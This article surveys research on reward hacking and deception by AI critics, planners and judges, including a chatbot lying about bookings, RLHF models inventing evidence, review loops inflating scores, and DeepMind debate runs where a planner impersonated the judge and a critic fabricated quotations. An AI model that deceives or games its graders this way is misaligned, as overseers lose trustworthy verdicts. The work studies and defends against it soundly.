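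Williams and colleagues' attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When they added safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, the chatbot scored better on the benchmarks but remained about as harmful in the therapy conversations. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

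The simulated users were built to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. A critic rated by its planner is more like a chatbot rated by its users, because it reads the planner's words before it replies.

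OpenAI ran into the same problem in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Because the company changed several things at once, it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

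### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a rater who is trying to be accurate is safer than a user who wants to be pleased. This is a different group from the one that studied critiques of critiques. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with automatic substitutes for people's ratings. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

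| Task and training reward | Increase in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. The story model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the tests people ran but failed other tests.

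The evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a standard example of training that teaches a model to mislead, is weaker than it looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the paper's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. The trained model could do little except guess and sound convincing, and in reruns it gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

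Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories and replaced the trained model with a newer one that reasoned before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did this only for the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. They found that the software had also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions for the programs, but they didn't retrain the model on those.

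The reruns only partly support the idea that a model learns to mislead when its reward can't depend on the truth. When the researchers brought back the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking they had seen with the old model did not return. The numbers in the table are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training with careful raters makes a model more misleading. Carroll also co-led the work on simulated users, and the article accepts that rewarding human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

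### What trained critics have done

There is less evidence from critics that were themselves trained, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) provides some. It trains a model to write critiques and rewards it partly for resembling critiques written by people. At first, the measure of resemblance was recall, the share of the human points that the model also made. The critic learned to write far too many points, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

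Suppose a person has listed four flaws in a plan. A critic that lists four points and matches three of the flaws has a recall of 0.75, while one that lists thirty points and matches all four has a recall of 1. The researchers switched to F1, which also takes account of how many of the critic's points match. The first critic's F1 is still 0.75, but the second's is 0.24.

In longer training runs, the critic also learned to exploit the new measure. It repeated identical points, its replies became extremely long, and the reward for resembling human critiques rose while the reward for the final result fell. The researchers had to notice this loophole before they could close it, which they did by instructing the model that measured the resemblance to check for repetition first.

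A more direct conflict of interest arises when the same model does the work and grades it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examined this case with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks. When the model's own grade set its reward, inflating the grade always yielded more reward than an honest attempt at the task. The same problem arises whenever one model is both planner and critic and the critic's score feeds into the reward.

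### Review loops whose scores inflate

Scores can rise without any training if a planner keeps revising for the same reviewer. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays for college applications. A language model graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the same model, under a different prompt, rewrote it. They repeated this five times. Three human readers per essay graded every version by the same criteria without seeing the discussion.

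When GPT-3.5 was both writer and reviewer, the reviewer's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off or fell. A fresh copy of the reviewer, which saw only the current essay, gave scores close to those of the human readers. So the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as the judge.

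The reviewer's scores drifted away from the human scores when the reviewer and the writer had seen the same number of earlier rounds. When one had seen more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores for its output rose in the later rounds. The easiest precaution is to have a fresh copy of the model, or a different model, do the final scoring.

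More recent studies use scientific papers instead of college essays, and there automated review has real consequences. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had one model, Qwen3.6-35B, spend ten rounds reviewing and editing each of 984 papers submitted to language technology conferences. They tried three sets of instructions, including one that allowed only cosmetic changes and one that let the editor invent results. They report higher overall scores for 36% of the papers and describe this kind of gaming as effective in specific scenarios.

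How much this matters depends on whether the scores were informative in the first place. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen's scores differed from the average human score by 0.75, even with the prompt that matched human reviewers best. Giving every paper a 2.5 would have been closer, with an average error of 0.68. Human reviewers didn't agree much with each other either, with a correlation of only 0.26 between their scores for the same paper.

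Rewriting can raise a reviewer's scores even when the writer and reviewer are different models. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 conference papers once, without any new research. The same two models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as reviewers, and for all three, more scores went up than down. One of the four rewriting prompts told the writer to try to subvert the reviewer, so not all of the gain came from polishing. Still, using a different model as the reviewer is a weaker safeguard than the essay experiment suggests.

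These experiments all used untrained models, so they show that the scores can be inflated, but not that a trained critic would learn to inflate them. But training on the reviewer's score would reward a critic for recommending these same edits.

### Models that give way to each other

A planner may also flatter the critic by dropping a correct answer simply because the critic objected. *ReCrit*, which trains for good transitions between answers, defines sycophancy this way. Testing the planner alone can't reveal the problem, because it appears only after the critic objects.

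The same thing happens when several models discuss a question as equals. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one after reading the others' reasoning. A prompt that offered a payoff for correct answers did not reduce these changes. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which discussion lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, and others in which premature agreement left a group less accurate than a single model.

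The models in these discussions weren't trained on approval, so the discussions are only an analogy for a critic that flatters. They apply more directly to the planner. A planner that gives way easily turns a critic's false objection into a wrong answer, even if the critic doesn't intend to mislead. But training planners to resist all objections would be a mistake, because giving way is also how one model adopts another's correct answer, as *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) points out.

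### Worse than no critic

In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can leave its user worse off than having none, whereas most studies of critics measure how much they help. They studied AutoML (automated machine learning), in which software searches for a good way to make predictions from a table of data. The critic was Llama-3.1-8B, prompted but not trained.

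For each dataset, the researchers prepared 96 set-ups, each with its own type of model, treatment of the data and settings. The search then worked as follows:

1. The search tries one set-up and receives its score on a validation set.
2. The critic reads all the results so far, gives its assessment and names the next set-up.
3. After eight rounds, the search returns the set-up with the best validation score.
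4. The researchers measure how well that set-up does on separate test data.

For comparison, they ran the same search with random choices and no critic. The score was AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The search with the critic did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. A typical loss in AUC was about 0.03. The worst was on Adult, where AUC fell by 0.245, from about 0.93 to 0.68. Even an idealised critic improved on random search by at most about 0.005.

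If the critic's reply didn't name an available set-up, the search chose one at random. This never happened on Adult, where the loss was largest, so garbled replies don't explain that loss. It happened in 18 of 64 rounds on the one dataset where the critic did slightly better than random search.

The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction. In an older ten-round run, the same critic lost only 0.0002 on Adult. In a later eight-round test on six datasets, the average loss was 0.005. The largest losses occurred when the model always chose its most likely reply, so one unlucky sequence of choices could recur in several of the eight repetitions. The audit also can't show whether the advice was bad or the model used it badly, because a single call produces both the critique and the next choice.

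### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Du and colleagues tested which mistakes do the most harm by replacing a good search strategy's choices with either random ones or the worst untried set-up. Even when every choice was random, the loss was at most 0.005. Deliberately choosing the worst untried set-up in every round caused a loss of between 0.019 and 0.093. On most datasets, though, the search had to make the worst choice in 60% to 90% of rounds before the loss exceeded 0.01.

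The search tolerates so many bad choices because it keeps the best result it has found. A bad choice only uses up a round in which a random choice might have found something better. A critic does real harm by repeatedly steering the search away from the good set-ups.

Du and colleagues express this in a simple model with three numbers:

- q is the probability that the critic gives good advice in a given round.
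- m is the value of good advice, measured in random tries. If m is 3, it is as good as trying three set-ups at random and keeping the best.
- β is the probability that the critic wastes the round.

In the remaining rounds, the critic is no better or worse than chance. The average round is then worth

$$qm + (1-q-\beta) = 1 + q(m-1) - \beta$$

random tries. A round without a critic is worth one, so the critic comes out ahead only if

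$$q(m-1) > \beta$$

If q = 0.3 and m = 3, the left side is 0.6. If the critic wastes 30% of the rounds, eight rounds are worth 10.4 random tries. If it wastes 70%, they are worth only 7.2, so random search is better.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suppose half of all set-ups are good and the rest are useless, so a random try succeeds 50% of the time. With q = 0.3, m = 3 and β = 0.3, the critic succeeds only 46.25% of the time, because one try is often enough and three tries in a round are much less than three times as likely to succeed. If only one set-up in a thousand is good, the same critic finds it about 1.3 times as often as a random try. The condition therefore works best when improvements are rare. Nobody has measured q, m or β for a real critic, and the formula is more useful for explaining results than for predicting whether a given critic will help.

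### Stronger critics and longer searches

Stronger critics generally did less harm, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The table shows the change in AUC relative to random search. The last column shows each critic's largest loss on any dataset. Most critics were tested on six datasets, and the smallest on four.

| Critic | Adult | Electricity | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, 3B (2025) | −0.210 | −0.064 | 0.210 |
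| Llama 3.1, 8B (2024) | −0.245 | −0.072 | 0.245 |
| Ministral, 8B (2025) | +0.001 | −0.012 | 0.012 |
| Ministral, 14B | +0.001 | +0.012 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3, 32B | +0.001 | +0.008 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.011 | −0.031 | 0.031 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.002 | +0.006 | 0.001 |

The 70-billion-parameter critic did worse than random search on five of the six datasets, while a newer 8-billion-parameter model avoided the large losses. But Du and colleagues chose these datasets partly because the original critic had done badly on them, so some improvement was likely with any other critic.

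The original critic's losses almost disappeared in a larger search, with 250 set-ups and 20 rounds. On the Adult dataset, the change in AUC went from −0.245 to +0.0003. The researchers enlarged the search space and the number of rounds together, so they can't say which helped. More rounds seem the more likely explanation, because in a separate test with a deliberately harmful critic, enlarging the space without adding rounds increased the damage.

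The critic's effect also depends on the kind of task. The same 8-billion-parameter critic made no clear difference on credit scoring and text classification but helped slightly with forecasting and document retrieval.

### Checking advice before using it

The most direct safeguard is to run the task without the critic and compare the results. This took little extra work in this audit because Du and colleagues had scored all 96 set-ups in advance. Elsewhere, it roughly doubles the work, and noisy tasks need several repetitions. The researchers also tried a short pilot that flagged critics whose suggestions often fell below the best result so far. The pilot failed because a good critic finds a strong set-up almost immediately, and nearly everything it suggests afterwards looks worse.

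A second safeguard is to skip the critic for one round and choose at random whenever its last suggestion didn't improve on the best result so far. On six datasets, this turned an average loss of 0.0054 relative to random search into a gain of 0.0005. A detector trained to recognise bad advice had an AUC of about 0.98, but the search using it still ended 0.0002 below random search. Neither method was safe on every dataset.

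The simple check needs no extra model calls. But it reacts only after bad advice has used up a round, and it depends on a trustworthy score, which may not exist for an essay or a research plan. If the check is also part of the critic's training, the critic may learn to get past it, as the booking chatbot did when a filter removed its lies.

Improving the critic is another option, but more computation doesn't necessarily help. On the Adult dataset, asking the critic to reason step by step reduced the loss from 0.278 to 0.041 in one set of runs. Sampling five such replies per round took five times as many calls, and the loss was higher, at 0.071. Training the critic on the best choices from seven datasets brought performance on the eighth back to about the level of random search, but never reliably above it.

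### Approving single steps

A different approach is to stop rewarding the critic for distant results. *MONA*, a 2025 paper on reward hacking over several steps, is named after its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step can get credit for a reward that arrives much later. Under MONA, each step is trained only on

$$r^I + r^A$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects.

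This removes the critic's incentive to spoil the first draft. An overseer reads the early advice, expects it to make the draft worse and gives it a low rating. The large improvement that follows doesn't increase the reward for that advice. More generally, training doesn't reward the critic for a scheme whose benefit comes only later and whose purpose the overseer can't see.

The method requires more supervision, because an overseer has to assess every piece of advice. The critic may also fail to learn good advice whose value the overseer can't foresee. The reward also depends on approval again, which brings back the risk of flattery. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff on the grounds that single-step reward hacking is easier to address than multi-step reward hacking.

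Whether that is true for a critic depends a lot on who approves. An overseer who didn't write the plan gives the critic less information than the planner does, especially if the critic doesn't know who the overseer is.

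## Debate training at Google DeepMind

In a debate, too, someone who didn't write the plan decides whether to approve it. The critic addresses a separate judge, whose votes set the rewards of both the planner and the critic. The best evidence on the effects of this reward comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues trained a planner and a critic against each other on mathematics problems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) credit this experiment with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but add that preventing exploitation of the judge remains an open problem.

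### One model in both roles

The planner and the critic are the same model with different prompts. That model is comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge solves about two thirds of them on its own. The planner solves slightly fewer at first but overtakes the judge after a little training.

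The judge votes eight times. The planner's reward is its share of the votes, r, and the critic's is 1 − r, minus a penalty if the critique exceeds a word limit. Both players reason in private first, and the judge sees only what they write afterwards. The judge's prompt instructs it to ignore persuasive language and warns that the critic has been told to find flaws even in a correct solution.

For each problem, the training software picks one turn at random, either the solution or the critique. It samples several versions of that turn, continues the debate from each version to a verdict, and updates the model on that turn only. Caddie branches in much the same way. So about half of each batch trains the model as planner and half trains it as critic. As in the 2018 proposal, users of the finished model get only the planner's first answer, with no critic or judge.

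Kenton and colleagues compared four ways of rewarding the planner:

| Set-up | Who writes before the verdict | What sets the planner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Planner | Judge's votes |
| Critique | Planner, critic | Judge's votes |
| Critique and rebuttal | Planner, critic, planner again | Judge's votes |
| True answers | Planner | Match with the answer key |

The first is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The last shows roughly how well the planner could do with a judge that made no mistakes. The other three use the answer key only to measure the results.

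### Telling persuasion from progress

When the planner's reward rises, it may be solving more problems, or the judge may be accepting more wrong answers. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues track how well the judge's verdicts match the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here a and b are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and c and d are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

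Suppose a planner gets 70 of 100 answers right, and its skill never changes. The invented numbers below show what happens to the coefficient when one side learns to fool the judge.

| | Before training | Planner fools the judge | Critic fools the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Planner's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
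| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The planner's reward goes up in one case and down in the other, but the judge's MCC falls in both. Kenton and colleagues therefore define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. This definition is slightly too broad, because a planner that stops making obvious mistakes leaves only subtle ones for the judge to find, which could lower the MCC without any persuasion. A fall in MCC is better evidence of hacking when the planner's accuracy falls at the same time.

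### Two points at the peak

With the judge alone, the planner's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined, along with the judge's MCC. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems the model hadn't trained on.

| Planner's training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate with one critique | 74.7% |
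| True answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as debate recovering about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

This is a ratio of two small differences, so it is quite uncertain. If the figure for debate were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two figures were unchanged, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The figure for true answers also comes from a single training run, compared with three runs for the judge alone and four for debate. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate really has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

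The later decline matters more than these two points because developers need an answer key to find the peak. Without one, they would see only the judge's votes, which keep improving as the planner gets worse, so they would have no reason to stop training. Comparing the peaks therefore favors the judge-alone planner by assuming a stopping point that nobody could have chosen in practice.

Slower learning may explain part of debate's stability. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the planner, so any reward hacking would have taken longer to appear. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held, which suggests slow learning wasn't the only cause. A judge-alone run at the lower rate would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

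### How the planner fools a judge alone

In one published example, the judge-alone planner gave a wrong answer to a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of the pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon. The planner assumed that letter 9 always comes next and answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain.

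The planner then added a long series of approving comments under the names of the critic and the judge. In one, it wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", though this run had no critic. The judge accepted the answer. About 90% of the planner's solutions contained such impersonations when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

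Tricks of this kind carry over easily to new problems. When the planner trained on true answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but when it trained with the judge alone, the two were close. The contrast was greater when the planner trained on a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on nearly every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, training on even a few tasks where the model can fool the judge could teach it habits that affect many other tasks.

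Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better, and the planner learned to exploit the judge faster than before. In the other, the planner had to write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. Preliminary runs that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train with the planner, though there is evidence that a frozen critic can be enough.

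### What the critic learned to write

With the standard judge, the critic learned to point out steps that the planner really had skipped or claims that it hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Quibbling won a few votes but rarely a majority. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

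At its best, the critic worked as its designers hoped. One problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The planner found a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. In fewer than 100 words, the critic replied that the quantity couldn't reach the bound, because a cubic equation would then have only one real root and the problem needed three. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

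In another example, the planner's solution was correct, but the critic claimed to have found "the single, outcome-changing error" and said the planner had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra, found that the planner had handled the case properly, and ruled for the planner. The quoted phrase comes from the critic's prompt, where it describes the error the critic should identify when a solution is wrong, but the critic had learned to use it when the solution was right too.

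Most of the debate runs used a prompt that describes the critic as an "Honest Broker", tells it to confirm correct solutions, and calls misleading the judge a direct failure of the role. A second prompt tells the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution is correct. The critic ended up equally adversarial with both prompts.

This is expected given the reward, since the critic can win a few votes by bluffing against a correct solution but none by honestly confirming it. The prompt influences what the critic writes at the start of training, but each update makes the critique with the higher reward more likely. Training an honest critic therefore requires changing what is rewarded.

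### The price of a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the planner's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think the critic's advantage comes partly from going second, because it can adapt its argument to the finished solution, while the planner has to prepare for every possible objection.

If the critic always wins, correct and incorrect solutions both receive almost no votes, so their rewards are the same and the planner can't learn to favour the correct ones. To prevent this, the experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. The critic could still reason in private at any length. Training went similarly with all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more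 bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. The planner's accuracy still remained stable.

The limit works because it removes something that wrongly sways the judge. Google warns businesses in its own guidance that AI judges can favour longer answers and give too much weight to formatting, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

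But a short critique can demonstrate only some kinds of flaw. The critic's objection about the cubic equation fits in a few sentences because the judge can work out the rest. If a flaw takes 400 words to demonstrate, the critic has to assert it without proof, and the judge may reasonably ignore it. The planner then gets full reward for solutions with that kind of flaw, and training can make them more common. This problem is probably worse for long research plans than for competition problems, because a flaw in a long plan may depend on several facts from different parts of it, and explaining how they conflict takes space.

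Using people as judges might not solve the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 68 debates about detective mysteries with known culprits. They tested four rhetorical tactics, including verbosity, and found that human judges were sensitive to such manipulation.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues made the judge depend more on the debate by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it had little chance of solving a problem unaided. The planner trained with this weakened judge alone soon learned to fool it. Adding a critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal to the critique slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the planner became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single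 critique. A rebuttal didn't help the standard judge, probably because its verdicts were already reliable.

The critic's behavior became much worse. It mostly bluffed instead of examining the mathematics, and the judge was easily swayed. It routinely invented quotations from the planner's solution or claimed that the planner had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Its valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes.

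The judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations in these bluffs by rereading it. Obfuscated arguments are different, because neither side can find the flaw in them. A rebuttal lets the planner point out the fabrication, which may be why rebuttals helped. But the planner's rebuttals deteriorated too, with their own capital letters and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues see the better verdicts as tentative evidence for longer debates, though they admit that neither side behaved as they had hoped.

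In a published example, the planner correctly solved a problem about numbers x and y with xʸ = yˣ. The critic urged the judge to look carefully at the planner's use of a derivative but named no error. The planner replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

Debate doesn't help every AI judge, even when the debaters haven't been trained to win. Carro and colleagues had two copies of the same model argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading the debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. So a developer can't assume that a critic will improve a given judge's verdicts, and it makes sense to test this before training starts.

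### Models with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate could correct a model told to deceive. They instructed the planner to solve each problem correctly in private and then present a convincing wrong answer. At first it tried, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, the planner ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a planner given the normal prompt.

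This also happened with the judge alone, so the critic was only partly responsible. The judge accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones, and the planner got more reward by disobeying. As before, adding the critic raised the peak and kept the verdicts reliable for longer.

In one run with the weakened judge, the critic was also prompted to mislead, by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. After training, it still fabricated arithmetic errors and invented flaws, and the judge still believed it. The planner stopped following its instruction to deceive because deception lost it votes, but the critic kept attacking correct solutions because the reward favoured doing so. Together with the failure of the "Honest Broker" prompt, this suggests that training preserves whichever instructions increase reward.

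Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that follows a deceptive prompt may abandon deception more readily than one that learned it in earlier training. The planner and critic could also cooperate if both wanted to deceive the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both sides are really trying to win.

### Paying the critic for the truth

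If the reward favours bluffing, the obvious alternative is to pay the critic for getting the judge to the right verdict. That requires an answer key, but it can show what the critic is capable of. Kenton and colleagues therefore froze the planner and trained only the critic, with two different rewards:

| Reward | What earns it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For judging | The critic's own assessment matches the answer key | The critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well |
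| For convincing | The frozen judge's verdict matches the answer key | The critic improved only slowly |

Under the second reward, the critic earns r when the solution is correct and 1 − r when it is wrong, so a bluff against a correct solution lowers its reward. The first result shows that the model can recognise wrong answers. The difficulty is getting the judge to agree. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a bad summary and explaining what was wrong with it, but here the judge may be as much at fault as the critic.

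Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge is too stubborn or its votes are too noisy. If a stubborn judge gives a wrong solution seven of its eight votes regardless of the critique, every critique gets a reward of 0.125, and training can't identify the better ones. Noise has a similar effect, because a good critique may get a lower reward than a bad one by chance. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that noise in the judge's feedback can do disproportionate damage to learning. It also finds that making the debaters compete can be worse for learning than letting them cooperate.

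The judge's task may add to the problem, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is bad. If the critic proves that the third step is invalid, the answer could still be right, so the judge has to work out the answer itself to be sure. Kenton and colleagues admit that this removes part of the theoretical advantage of debate, where the judge should only have to check one small point. If the judge could reject any solution with a serious error, the critic's job would be easier, but training would then penalise correct answers with faulty derivations.

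The slow progress casts some doubt on the hope behind the original debate proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. With this judge, the critic learned to win by attacking everything more easily than it learned to convince the judge of the truth. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and opponents differed, and the paper warns against comparing the rewards directly.

### Whether the critic may lie

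In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that the debate is still working as intended if the critic lies. Only the planner's first answer matters to them, and they "mostly do not care" what the critic does as long as that answer improves. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty.

Nobody relies on the critique after training, so a lie can affect the planner only through the judge's votes, which may still be useful. Suppose that without a critic, correct solutions get 90% of the votes and wrong ones get 60%, and that an aggressive critic lowers these to 70% and 20%. The judge now treats correct solutions less fairly, but the difference between the two has grown from 30 points to 50, so the planner has more to gain from being correct. Attacks on wrong solutions are usually more effective because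 there is a real flaw to attack.

The experiment with two misleading prompts supports this argument by showing that, on these problems, a planner can learn from a critic that lies. The critic fabricated errors throughout, and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the planner reached about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary debate with that judge.

The argument fails if lies work equally well against correct and wrong solutions, as seems to have happened without word limits. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy collapse because they had an answer key. Without one, developers would have to infer the problem from the critic's frequent wins, though a critic may also win often because the plans are bad. The attorney comparison doesn't help either, because real attorneys aren't allowed to invent evidence. The post concedes that the critic fell short of the ideal by using capital letters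 and demanding that the judge rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

Using one model for both roles creates a further problem, because the model that answers users has also practised inventing quotations and exaggerating flaws. Developers who discard its critiques still keep the weights that produced them. Encouragingly, its solutions didn't show the worst tricks of the judge-alone planner, but the experiment measured only mathematics. Nobody checked, for instance, whether the model became less honest when asked to review a colleague's work. This matters because Kenton and colleagues' own main reason for debate training is the risk that bad behaviour rewarded on one task will spread to others. Separate models would avoid the problem but need twice the memory.

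The same blog post suggests that developers could sometimes run the full debate after training, to catch undesirable behaviour. If the critic rarely concedes, a supervisor would learn almost nothing from the fact that it objected, though the judge could still pick out the valid objections. For example, if 75% of plans are sound, and the critic attacks 95% of those and 99% of the unsound ones, an attack raises the probability that a plan is unsound only from 25% to about 26%.

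Anyone who reads the debate may also come away with false or one-sided beliefs, even if the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can cause this without lying. Several true arguments may be enough to win, and the debater can choose the ones that also influence the reader on another matter. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can bias its statements slightly without affecting the outcome, and the hidden information they convey adds up over the rounds. Debate is fairly safe in this respect when its only audience is a frozen judge that produces only votes during training, but not when a manager reads the debate before approving a budget.

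The argument is weakest when the critique goes back to the planner. Suppose the planner is right 74.7% of the time, the critic objects to every answer, and the planner corrects 30% of its wrong answers after an objection. If it also changes 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy stays at about 75%. If a more persuasive critic raises that share to 30%, accuracy falls to about 60%. The revision rates are invented, because Kenton and colleagues never had the planner revise its answer. But a critic trained to win votes has had plenty of practice making correct answers look wrong, and its reward never depended on whether following its advice would help.

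## Does the critic in a debate need training?

Training a critic against the planner takes up half of every batch and teaches the critic to bluff. A frozen critic, which gets a prompt but no training, would avoid both problems. Kenton and colleagues ruled it out after preliminary runs, but two other studies from 2026 found that an untrained critic can help a good deal. Neither of those two studies trained a planner against the critic.

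Earlier evidence favoured training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were right 4 percentage points more often after the debaters had trained against each other. But those debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions, and half of those answers were wrong. A critic that has to attack every answer argues for the wrong side whenever the planner is right, which can be most of the time.

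### Better answers and worse verdicts

The experiment most similar to DeepMind's is by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), and Kenton and colleagues discuss it as concurrent work. It used the harder problems from MATH, the set of competition problems on which Xi and colleagues had tested their critics. The planner and the critic were both Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the short version of the debate, the critic replied once to the planner's solution. In the long version, the planner then answered the critique and the critic replied again.

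The planner's accuracy rose during training in every set-up. With the Llama judge, planners trained with either kind of debate ended up more accurate than the planner trained with the judge alone, but less accurate than the one trained on true answers. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, all four set-ups led to similar accuracy, probably because that judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

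In the long debate with the Llama judge, however, the verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

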